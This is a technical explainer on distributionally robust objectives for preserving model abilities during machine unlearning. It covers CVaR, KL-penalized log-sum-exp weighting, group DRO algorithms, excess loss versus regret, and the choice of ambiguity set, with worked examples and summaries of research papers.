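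Take the worst 10% of the example, and suppose that all the examples in a group have the same damage. Group D fills 3 of the 10 percentage points and group C the other 7, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.03(0.90) + 0.07(0.10)}{0.10} = 0.34.$$

The second form gives the same answer with $b = 0.10$, since $0.10 + (0.03 \times 0.80)/0.10 = 0.34$. If damage varied within groups, the worst 10% would also include the worst examples from A and B, and CVaR could only be higher.

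Setting $\kappa$ to 1 recovers the mean of 0.0585. At 3% or below, only group D is left and CVaR equals the maximum.

In practice, each training step uses only a small batch. Levy and colleagues show that computing CVaR within each batch underestimates it on average, although in their experiments the error was negligible with batches as small as 10. In the four-group example, 74% of random batches of 10 contain nothing from group D. The worst tenth of a batch of 10 is one example, and its damage averages 0.30, compared with a true CVaR of 0.34.

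### The KL ball and the log-sum-exp

A third way to limit the weights is to keep them close to the original shares $p_g$. The KL divergence measures how far they have moved:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_g q_g \log\frac{q_g}{p_g}.$$

One version sets a hard limit, $\text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) \le \rho$, and the distributions within it form a KL ball of radius $\rho$. A more convenient version subtracts a penalty. Writing $\Delta_g$ for the damage to group $g$, its value is

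$$V_\tau = \max_{q}\Bigl\{\sum_g q_g \Delta_g - \tau \sum_g q_g \log\frac{q_g}{p_g}\Bigr\}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, and a high temperature makes it expensive to depart from the shares. The maximum has an exact formula, which *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) derives for equally weighted examples. The same steps work for groups with unequal shares. Add a multiplier $\nu$ for the condition that the weights sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $q_g$ to zero:

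$$\Delta_g - \tau\Bigl(\log\frac{q_g}{p_g} + 1\Bigr) - \nu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_g = \frac{p_g\, e^{\Delta_g/\tau}}{\sum_h p_h\, e^{\Delta_h/\tau}}.$$

Each group's weight is its share multiplied by an exponential of its damage, then rescaled. Substituting these weights back into the objective gives

$$V_\tau = \tau \log \sum_g p_g\, e^{\Delta_g/\tau},$$

a function known as the log-sum-exp. The inner maximum has disappeared, leaving a smooth function of the damages. At a temperature of 0.2, the sum in the example is 3.85, its logarithm is 1.35, and the value is about 0.27.

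Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the same function under the name of tilted loss, with $t = 1/\tau$. They prove that the mean and the maximum are its two limits. At high temperatures, $e^{\Delta_g/\tau}$ is close to $1 + \Delta_g/\tau$, which makes $V_\tau$ close to the mean. At low temperatures, the worst group's term dominates the sum. If that group has share $p_{\text{worst}}$ and damage $\Delta_{\max}$, then

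$$\Delta_{\max} - \tau \log\frac{1}{p_{\text{worst}}} \;\le\; V_\tau \;\le\; \Delta_{\max},$$

and the gap closes as $\tau$ goes to zero. In the example, the value is 0.073 at a temperature of 1, 0.27 at 0.2 and 0.72 at 0.05. A low temperature also makes training harder. Li, Beirami and colleagues show that the bound on the function's curvature grows in proportion to $1/\tau$ as the maximum comes nearer, so gradient steps have to be smaller.

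The hard limit leads to the same family of weights. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that when the limit binds, the solution has the same exponential form, and the radius determines the temperature. The dual formula for the ball is

$$\max_{\text{KL}(q \Vert p) \le \rho}\;\sum_g q_g\Delta_g \;=\; \min_{\tau > 0}\Bigl\{\tau\rho + \tau\log\sum_g p_g\, e^{\Delta_g/\tau}\Bigr\}.$$

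In the example, a radius of 1.86 corresponds to a temperature of 0.2. The ball objective subtracts no penalty, so its value at that radius is 0.64. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/0.03) \approx 3.51$, the ball includes the distribution with all its weight on group D, and the value is the maximum, 0.90.

### The weights each objective gives

| Objective | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
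| Mean | 0.0585 | 60% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.34 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| KL penalty, temperature 0.2 | 0.27 | 17.2% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These are also the weights on each group's gradient, so they determine how strongly the next training step pushes down each group's damage. An objective's value is a poor guide to these weights. CVaR has a higher value than the KL objective but gives group D less than half the weight. The KL objective's value is the average damage under its weights, 0.64, minus a penalty of 0.37.

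CVaR gives group C more weight than group D, although group D is nine times as badly damaged. With a fraction of 10%, no group can receive more than ten times its share, which limits group D's weight to 30%. A developer who uses CVaR to protect a small group therefore needs a fraction no larger than that group's share, and must know roughly what that share is.

The objectives also differ in which changes count as improvements. Suppose an update cuts group D's damage from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises group A's from 0.02 to 0.04. The mean rises slightly to 0.0615, while CVaR falls to 0.25, the KL value to 0.12 and the maximum to 0.60. Only training on the average objective would reject this update.

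The KL objective depends heavily on its starting weights. With equal starting weights instead of shares, its value at the same temperature is 0.63, and group D gets 96% of the weight. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, use equal weights as their baseline and add a KL penalty to keep all the weight from going to one group. But they also multiply each group's mean loss by its share and by the number of groups, so that equal weights reproduce the average objective. In the four-group example, with a penalty of 0.2, this scaling would multiply group D's damage by 0.038, only slightly more than the 0.03 used in the plain mean. A developer who wants to protect small groups therefore needs to know whether an implementation compares mean losses or total losses.

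### The retention objective

For unlearning and safety fine-tuning, the worst-case term replaces only the retain half of the standard objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \max_{g}\,\Delta_g(\theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the retention weight from the standard objective, and $\Delta_g$ can be a group's raw loss or its excess loss over a reference model. The forget loss does not depend on the group weights, so the problem is the same as

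$$\min_\theta\,\max_q\;\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\sum_g q_g\,\Delta_g(\theta).$$

A developer can replace the maximum with CVaR or the log-sum-exp, but has to retune $\alpha$ in each case. Switching from the mean to the maximum multiplies the weight on group D's loss by 33 and reduces the weight on the other three groups' losses to zero. While group D's damage is 0.90, group A's could rise from 0.02 to 0.80 without changing the objective.

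Definitions of successful unlearning often use the average too. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) requires the model's average loss on the retain set to stay close to its value before unlearning. The worst-group version would require this for each group. With a tolerance of 0.06, the model in the example passes the average test but fails the group test on C and D.

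A developer can also impose that tolerance directly, as a retention floor:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_g(\theta) \le \varepsilon_g \;\text{ for every group } g.$$

This avoids having to find a suitable $\alpha$, but there may be no model that forgets enough and meets every floor. The floors are hardest to meet for groups close to the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) leaves the adjacent group out of one of its training objectives because that group's gradients conflict with forgetting. When ordinary constrained training lowered the loss on that group, it also lowered the loss on similar forget examples. It raised the loss on less similar forget examples, which kept the mean forget loss up even though the model had hardly forgotten some examples.

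### The online algorithm

Computing the exact maximum at every step would require a pass over all the groups. Sagawa and colleagues instead update the group weights and the model together, one example or small batch at a time. The weights start out equal, and each step has four parts:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal chances, and draw an example $x$ from it.
2. Raise that group's weight exponentially with its loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell(x;\theta)}$.
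3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(x;\theta)$.

The step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights change, and $\eta_\theta$ controls how fast the model changes. The exponential update gives exactly the weights that maximize the latest estimate of the weighted loss minus a KL penalty at temperature $1/\eta_q$. This penalty measures divergence from the previous weights, whereas the one in the KL objective measures it from the shares.

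Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.1 and the four groups' damages stay fixed. If the first draw comes from group D, its weight rises from 25% to 26.7%. After 50 draws from each group, the weights are proportional to $e^{0.1 \times 50 \times \Delta_g}$, and group D has 96%. This is the KL solution at a temperature of 0.2 with equal starting weights. After 100 draws from each, group D has 99.9%. In real training, the growing weight should lower group D's loss, and other groups start to gain weight once their losses exceed group D's.

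An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues selected the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and consider the gradual updates in their own algorithm important for stability. Training with their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same family of methods to language models. It sorts problems into groups by how often the model solves them and uses a related exponential update to concentrate training on groups that stay hard.

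Unlearning needs one adjustment. Because the algorithm picks each of the $m$ groups with probability $1/m$, its average gradient is $1/m$ times the gradient of the weighted loss. In ordinary group DRO, this only changes the effective step size. When the objective also has a forget loss, the retain gradient needs a factor of $m$ to keep the balance that $\alpha$ sets:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\bigl(\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, m\, q_g\, \nabla \ell(x;\theta)\bigr).$$

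To track damage instead of raw loss, the developer subtracts the reference model's loss on $x$ in step 2. The gradient in step 4 stays the same because the reference model is fixed.

A developer can also draw batches from the pooled retain set, as in the basic algorithm described in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026). The developer then multiplies each example's gradient by $q_g/p_g$ to correct for its group's size, and updates the group weights only every few steps. For group D at a weight of 70%, that factor is 23. Most small batches would contain no example from the group, and the rest would produce a very large step. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues note that this kind of sampling makes updates from small groups noisier. Their own method, designed for training with privacy guarantees, fills each batch in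 proportion to the group weights.

### The guarantee for convex losses

A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses. For this case, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on how far the algorithm's result is from the best attainable worst-group loss. They average the parameters over all $T$ steps and call the excess $\varepsilon_T$:

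$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\bigl(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2\log m\bigr)}{T}}.$$

The constants $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. Doubling the number of groups takes at least four times as many steps to keep the same bound, because of the factor $m$ in front.

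Zhang, Bai and colleagues improve on this by drawing one example from every group at each step, which makes the updates less noisy. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-group loss, their method needs about $m\log m/\epsilon^2$ examples, compared with $m^2\log m/\epsilon^2$ for the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues. No method can do better than about $m/\epsilon^2$. If the groups were MMLU's 57 subjects, their method would need 57 times fewer examples than the earlier algorithm, ignoring constants. A second version draws only one example per step and needs the same total. It treats the choice of group as a bandit problem, in which the algorithm receives only the result of the option it picks.

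Neither guarantee holds for unlearning by gradient ascent, even for a linear model. Gradient ascent minimizes the negative of a convex loss, and adding that to the retain term usually makes the objective nonconvex.

### What is lost for neural networks

Neural network losses are not convex, so the bound above does not apply, and averaging parameters over many steps may not produce a good model. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that most theoretical guarantees for DRO still cover only convex problems. General methods for nonconvex min–max problems guarantee only a stationary point, where the slope is zero but the solution may be far from the best. Feoktistov and colleagues prove that a version using Adam, a common deep learning optimizer, converges on smooth nonconvex losses. This brings the theory closer to practice, but convergence alone does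 not ensure a low worst-group loss.

Cao and colleagues obtain a stronger result for a single artificial neuron, which is far simpler than a language model. Under conditions on the input data, their algorithm finds parameters whose weighted loss is at most a constant multiple of the best possible worst-group loss, plus a small error. The group weights in this bound are the worst ones for the best neuron, and may not be the worst ones for the neuron the algorithm finds.

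Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, ordinary training with some fixed set of group weights would lead to the group DRO solution, but such weights may not exist when losses are nonconvex. For example, there might be two groups and three possible models. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, the second has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. For any fixed weights that sum to 1, one of the first two models has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so it beats the third. Minimizing the maximum loss instead selects the third model, whose worst loss is 0.6 rather than 1. A developer who gives an adjacent group a fixed higher weight may therefore never reach the model that group DRO would choose.

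*STaR-DRO* (2026), a study of tasks with structured outputs, describes settings in which group weights become too concentrated on a few groups during training. To correct this, it uses only the part of a group's weight that exceeds an equal share and converts that excess into a capped multiplier. Groups without any excess keep their normal weight. In the four-group example, groups A, B and C would stay in training while group D received extra emphasis.

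Finally, a large network can often fit its whole training set, which leaves the maximum with little to do. If losses cannot be negative, a mean loss of $\bar L$ limits each group's loss to

$$L_g \le \frac{\bar L}{p_g}.$$

If the mean training loss is 0.001, a group that makes up 3% of the training data has a mean loss of at most 0.033. As the overall mean approaches zero, so does the highest group loss, and the same models satisfy both objectives. Those models may still do badly on new examples from a small group. Sagawa and colleagues observed this in networks trained to convergence, and found that group DRO had a clear advantage only when stronger regularization or early stopping kept the model from fitting every training example.

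## Damage relative to what: raw loss, excess loss and regret

A worst-case objective depends only on the group with the highest value, so the choice of what to measure matters. Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues define it, uses each group's raw loss. Suppose an intervention raises a model's loss on code from 0.60 to 0.90 and its loss on poetry from 3.00 to 3.02. The loss on poetry is high even for an excellent model because many different words could come next in a poem. A raw worst-group objective would put all its weight on poetry, which the intervention has barely damaged. Damage to code would not affect the objective until the loss on code passed 3.02, about five times its original level.

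Subtracting the original losses reverses the order, leaving 0.30 for code and 0.02 for poetry. If the online algorithm drew 50 times from each group, with a weight step size of 0.1 and these losses held fixed, code would end up with 0.0025% of the weight under raw loss and 80% under excess loss.

### Excess loss and regret

The damage figures in the four-group example were excess losses, $\Delta_g(\theta) = L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Regret is the special case in which each group has its own reference, the best available model for that group alone. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimizing the highest regret instead of the highest loss:

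$$\min_\theta \max_g \Bigl[L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')\Bigr].$$

Regret cannot fall below zero. Excess loss can, when a model does better than the reference.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two data sources and two candidate predictions, 0.3 and 0.6, scored by squared error. The first source always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every prediction has an expected loss of at least 0.25 on it.

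| Prediction | Loss on first source | Loss on second source | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the highest loss selects 0.6. This improves the result on the noisy source by 0.03 and worsens it on the predictable one by 0.21.

Their second example favours raw loss. One model has losses of 0 and 1 on two sources, another has 0.5 and 0.9, and a third has slightly more than 0.5 on the first source and exactly 0.4 on the second. Minimax regret selects the second model, because the third is slightly further from the best loss on the first source. Minimizing the highest loss selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Regret goes wrong here because the benchmark of 0 comes from a model that fails on the other source, and no single model can meet both benchmarks.

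### Choosing pretraining data with excess loss

Oren and colleagues subtracted a baseline in language-model training in 2019, using a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied the idea to the mixture of text on which developers pretrain a model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
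2. Train a second model of the same size with group DRO on excess loss, and record the average weight that each domain receives.
3. Train the full model, with 8 billion parameters, on data drawn in those proportions.

On The Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text, the method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's loss still fell on all 22 domains, with the highest domain loss dropping from 1.71 to 1.46 and the average from 1.64 to 1.40. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 points. Xie and colleagues also tried only the small model's raw loss, which favours the hardest domains, and only the reference model's loss with its sign reversed, which favours the easiest. Neither gave the same gains.

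These results are good evidence that excess loss can identify useful data, but weaker evidence for worst-case training itself. DoReMi discards the model trained with group DRO and keeps only the domain weights. When that model had 1 billion parameters, it did worse than an ordinarily trained model on all 22 domains, although its domain weights still helped a new model of the same size. In unlearning, a developer who trains a model on the worst-case objective usually releases that model.

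### Post-training with several sources

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, use excess loss in preference training. They first train a specialist model for each task, such as coding or harmlessness. They would like one general model whose mean loss on every task is no higher than the specialist's, which amounts to a retention floor with zero tolerance. Since they cannot solve that problem directly, they minimize the largest clipped excess loss:

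$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{x \in D_g}\max\bigl\{\ell(x;\theta) - \ell(x;\theta_g),\,0\bigr\},$$

where $D_g$ is the data for task $g$ and $\theta_g$ is its specialist. Clipping stops the training on examples where the general model already matches the specialist.

In a retain set, clipping would also keep improvements on some examples from cancelling out damage on others. If one example's loss rises by 0.4 and another's falls by 0.4, the mean excess loss is zero, but clipping the negative value to zero makes the mean 0.2. Clipping also counts random increases in loss as damage, so a group whose losses vary a lot from one training step to the next can look worse than it is.

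In October 2026, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, studied a setting with less information. At each step, the algorithm picks one of $K$ data sources and sees only the loss on a fresh batch from it. Its estimates for the other sources go out of date as the model changes. Zang and colleagues measure performance over $T$ steps by the dynamic minimax regret,

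$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\max_k L_k(\theta_t) - \max_k L_k(\theta^*)\Bigr],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the model with the lowest worst-source loss. Despite the name, this compares raw losses. It subtracts the same number from every source, so poetry would still count as the worst group in the opening example.

The DUCB-OGD algorithm keeps a moving average of each source's loss and adds a bonus that grows the longer the source is not sampled. It trains on the source with the highest total, so it returns to neglected sources even if they had low loss earlier. For convex losses, the average regret per step shrinks in proportion to $(K/T)^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. No algorithm with the same information can improve on that rate.

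The table compares the algorithm with drawing equally from all sources. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Model | Lowest source accuracy, equal → DUCB-OGD | Average accuracy, equal → DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 → 28.5 | 39.4 → 37.9 |
| Supervised | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 25.3 |
| Preference | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 → 79.3 | 80.5 → 81.6 |
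| Preference | Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 → 77.4 | 81.1 → 81.9 |
| GRPO, reasoning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 → 21.8 | 29.0 → 28.7 |
| GRPO, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9 → 84.9 | 84.1 → 87.7 |

The lowest accuracy rose in all six settings, while the average fell in three. Training took almost no extra time per step. In preference training, the algorithm did about as well as the resampling version of AutoMixAlign, which scored 80.3 and 77.4 on the two models but needs the specialists. However, each source in preference training starts with a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the model begins as a copy of the reference model. The raw losses therefore share a baseline, unlike those of code and poetry, so this comparison does not show that raw loss is generally as good as excess loss.

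Zang and colleagues also counted how often the worst source changed, using smoothed losses or rewards. Per 1,000 steps, it changed an average of 41 times in supervised training (3 to 124 across runs), 31 times in preference training and 20 times in GRPO. Some of these changes are probably swaps between sources with nearly equal losses, which worst-case training tends to produce. Frequent changes are a reason to update the source weights during training, but in preference training of Llama3.2-3B, fixed weights scored 80.2 on the worst source, better than either adaptive method. On Qwen2.5-3B they scored 75.0, below equal sampling. None of these experiments had a forget set, so they don't show how often the most damaged group changes during unlearning.

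### The original model as a ready-made baseline

Unlearning starts from a trained model, so most of the computation needed for a baseline is already done. One pass of the original model over the retain set gives a reference loss for every example, and the developer can regroup the examples later without running the model again. AutoMixAlign, by contrast, requires a separate training run for each task to get its baseline.

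The original model also meets all of its own baselines at once, so the retain set alone cannot create the conflict in Agarwal and Zhang's second example, where no model could match both benchmarks. Any unavoidable loss of ability in a group comes from the developer's added requirement that the model forget.

If the original model was already poor at something, a new model with zero excess loss relative to it is just as poor. That is acceptable if the goal is to avoid new damage, but a developer who also wants to improve weak groups needs a different target.

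### When retraining would lose the ability too

The more serious objection is that retraining without the forget set might cause some of the same damage. Measuring against the retrained model instead of the original can therefore change which group is worst. Suppose two groups both start with a loss of 1.0. Retraining raises the first to 1.4 and leaves the second at 1.0, while unlearning raises them to 1.5 and 1.3. The first group has the larger excess loss relative to the original model (0.5 against 0.3), but the second has the larger excess loss relative to the retrained model (0.3 against 0.1). Dolgova and Stich count only damage relative to the retrained model as collateral.

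Measuring damage against a retrained model leaves out any harm that retraining itself causes. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) deleted photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and retrained a classifier on the rest. When the deletions cut blond men from 0.8% of the data to 0.1%, accuracy on blond men fell by about 20 points. Accuracy on women without blond hair changed little, although their share of the data fell from 44% to 7%. An unlearned model that made as many errors on blond men as the retrained model would count as having done no collateral damage, even though the people who asked for their photographs to be deleted did not ask for worse results for everyone who resembles them.

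De Min and colleagues therefore aim to keep the original model's accuracy on each group. They retrain while drawing the remaining examples in the original group proportions, so each remaining blond man appears eight times as often as an example from a group whose share has not changed. The deleted photographs are not used in retraining, so they have no influence on the new model. On a scale where 100 means that group accuracies match the original's, this method scored 99.3 on CelebA, compared with 93.8 for plain retraining and 77.5 for retraining with group DRO on raw loss. Group DRO optimizes for the worst group regardless of how well the original model did on it, and De Min and colleagues found that it could even raise accuracy on the forget set.

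In this case, the remaining data could restore the ability. When an ability depends entirely on the deleted records, keeping it would conflict with the deletion request. Training the model to copy the original model's individual answers could also preserve traces of the deleted data. For privacy deletions, it is safer to use the original model's accuracy on each group as the target and learn the answers from the remaining data.

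The retrained model is not always a clear target, either. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets. With gradient ascent on a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters, the effect on a mathematics test ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 22.5. They prove that the predictions of linear models trained in different orders diverge exponentially as gradient ascent continues, so the models cannot all stay close to one retrained model. The theorem covers methods that use only the forget set, and adding a retain term may reduce the problem.

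When developers remove hazardous knowledge, they aim to limit what the model can do, regardless of which documents it learned from. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. So if unlearning the same knowledge damages those abilities, the method is at fault. Similarly, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how removing viral proteins from ESM3-open's training data substantially worsened its predictions for viral proteins but barely affected those for other proteins.

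The result for closely related abilities depends on how the developer defines the forget set. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models without medical text and used biology as the neighbouring ability to keep. Filtering individual medical tokens gave a lower biology loss than filtering whole documents, at the same medical loss. Both methods are forms of retraining without the forget set, but they give different baselines for biology.

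For both kinds of removal, loss relative to the original model is the better measure of harm to users. A biology student who no longer gets an answer is harmed even if a retrained model would also have failed to answer. Comparison with the retrained model, where one exists, shows how much of that harm a better method could avoid. This matters when setting tolerances, because training with a worst-case objective can keep prioritizing groups whose damage it cannot reduce.

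### Loss, accuracy and chance

Even with a fixed reference model, the scale affects the ranking. The following figures are invented.

| Group | Loss | Accuracy | Chance level | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, written answers | 0.50 → 1.10 | 95% → 90% | 0% | 5% |
| History, written answers | 1.20 → 1.50 | 90% → 70% | 0% | 22% |
| Virology, four choices | 1.10 → 1.30 | 45% → 30% | 25% | 75% |

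Code has the largest rise in loss, history the largest fall in accuracy, and virology the largest fall relative to chance. The last column is

$$\frac{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}} - c},$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. This measure makes multiple-choice and written tests easier to compare, but it is unreliable when the original model was itself close to chance. A fall from 27% to 25% on a four-choice test would count as a total loss, although it could easily be noise.

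Loss and accuracy also rank methods differently in practice. In supervised training of Qwen2.5-7B, Zang and colleagues found that a rival sampling method had higher worst-source token accuracy than DUCB-OGD (81.4% against 78.8%) but lower worst-task accuracy (27.5% against 28.5%).

The direction of change also matters, because a retention objective should count only drops in performance. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) removes young women from a face classifier and records whether accuracy rises or falls for each remaining group. It also reports a summary score that averages the sizes of these changes, so a gain of five points counts the same as a loss of five.

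Rathi and Radford convert loss into training compute by estimating how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the filtered model's loss. For their largest models, token filtering made learning medicine 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. Damage to code and poetry could be compared in the same unit, though this requires a series of models trained at different sizes. The ranking might differ from one based on excess loss, because a small rise in loss can take a lot of compute to undo where further training brings little improvement.

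Excess loss remains the practical choice for training because, unlike accuracy, it changes smoothly with the parameters. Its scale can differ between groups, so a developer can set a separate tolerance for each group, based on how far the group's above-chance accuracy on held-out questions falls as its loss rises.

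## Choosing the ambiguity set: which worst case to guard against

A worst-case objective protects a model only against the distributions in its ambiguity set. After deciding how to measure damage, a developer has to decide how far from the retain set to search for the distribution on which the model does worst. The ambiguity set needs to be large enough to include the patterns of use that matter, but not so large that the model is optimized for inputs nobody will send.

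### What the adversary may change

| Ambiguity set | What the adversary changes | What the developer supplies | Reaches material missing from the retain set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-divergence ball, CVaR | The weight of each example | A radius or a fraction | No |
| Group DRO | The weight of each group | Group labels | No |
| Wasserstein ball | The position of each example | A distance between examples and a budget | Yes, if it is close enough |

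An f-divergence measures how far the adversary's distribution $Q$ lies from the retain set's distribution $P$. It averages a convex function $\phi$, with $\phi(1)=0$, of the ratio $r(x)$ between the two probabilities:

$$D_\phi(Q \Vert P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[\phi(r(x))\bigr].$$

The KL divergence uses $\phi(r) = r\log r$. CVaR over the worst fraction $\kappa$ fits the same pattern, with a $\phi$ that is zero up to the cap of $1/\kappa$ and infinite above it. Choosing $\phi(r) = (r-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared ball, whose worst case is easy to work out. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss over the retain set. The ratio averages to 1, so within a ball of radius $\rho$

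$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mu = \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(r-1)(\ell-\mu)\bigr] \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The adversary can reach this limit as long as the radius is small enough that no weight has to be negative. The objective is then the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. In the four-group example, where group D has a 3% share and damage of 0.90, the standard deviation is 0.15. A radius of 1 gives a value of 0.21 and puts 20% of the weight on group D.

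Reweighting single examples rather than groups can also limit the loss on groups nobody named. If the loss averages 0.1 over the 10% of examples with the highest loss, it averages at most 0.1 on every group, named or not, that makes up at least 10% of the retain set. Group DRO covers only the named groups and their mixtures, but it covers them regardless of size.

A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move examples, at a cost equal to the distance moved. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the lowest average distance over all ways of turning one distribution into the other:

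$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

where $\gamma$ pairs points from $P$ with points from $Q$. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, a budget of $\delta$ can raise the expected loss by at most $K\delta$.

In the earlier two-dimensional example of random labelling, the only retained point was $(1, 0)$, the forgotten point was $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the model lost confidence at an unseen point, $(0.9, 0.3)$. Reweighting can't protect the unseen point, because a single retained point always has all the weight. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.32 around the retained point includes the unseen point, so the retention objective covers it. But a ball of radius 0.64 also includes the forgotten point, so the objective would start to counteract the forgetting.

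For text, slightly moving a sentence's internal representation may produce a point that matches no real sentence, and changing one word of a question may change its correct answer. A developer would need a distance under which nearby questions are both meaningful and harmless. Images are easier, which is why Ha and colleagues could shift pixels to probe the border of a forgotten class.

The unlearning method *Opt-Out* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wasserstein distance differently, to penalize the distance between the model's current and original parameters. The penalty limits how much the model changes and involves no worst case over data.

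### Worst-case sentences and worst-case topics

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, compared worst cases over single sentences with worst cases over topics. They wanted one language model that would work well on every kind of text in its training data, however rare. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per word (lower is better). A model trained only on Yelp reviews scored 32 on new reviews. When newswire text made up 90% of the training data, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, because ordinary training favours the common kind of text.

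Their first candidate was CVaR over sentences. They explain its weakness with a toy corpus of six sentences, one of which is ungrammatical and extremely rare. A model that minimizes mean loss gives that sentence almost no probability, as it should. With a small enough fraction, CVaR trains the model to produce all six equally often. Any large corpus contains some broken text, and a good language model has a high loss on it.

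Oren and colleagues therefore let the adversary reweight only topics. If $p_z$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training data, the adversary may choose any topic weights $q_z$ with

$$q_z \le \frac{p_z}{\kappa}, \qquad \sum_z q_z = 1,$$

and the mix of sentences within each topic stays fixed. A broken sentence can then gain weight only along with the rest of its topic. They found 10 topics automatically with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, and gave each sentence its most probable topic. They also subtracted a baseline for each topic, as in excess loss.

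During training, the algorithm ranks the topics by their average past loss and gives each one its maximum weight until the total reaches 1.

On the mixture with 10% reviews, this method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing half of the increase caused by the newswire text. It performed nearly as well as a version that used the true labels (reviews and news) instead of the 10 topics. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80 on every mixture, far worse than ordinary training. Removing the baseline instead did less harm, but the model then concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict.

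The choice of the fraction $\kappa$ mattered less. A poor choice raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, but on the mixture with 10% reviews, every value tested beat ordinary training. Small fractions made training unstable, so the experiments used values of at least 0.2 and gave every topic at least a tenth of its normal weight.

Reviews and newswire are easy to tell apart, so 10 automatically identified topics were enough. Unlearning often needs finer distinctions. Questions about culturing yeast and questions about culturing a pathogen could easily fall into one topic, although a developer wants to remove only the model's ability to answer the second.

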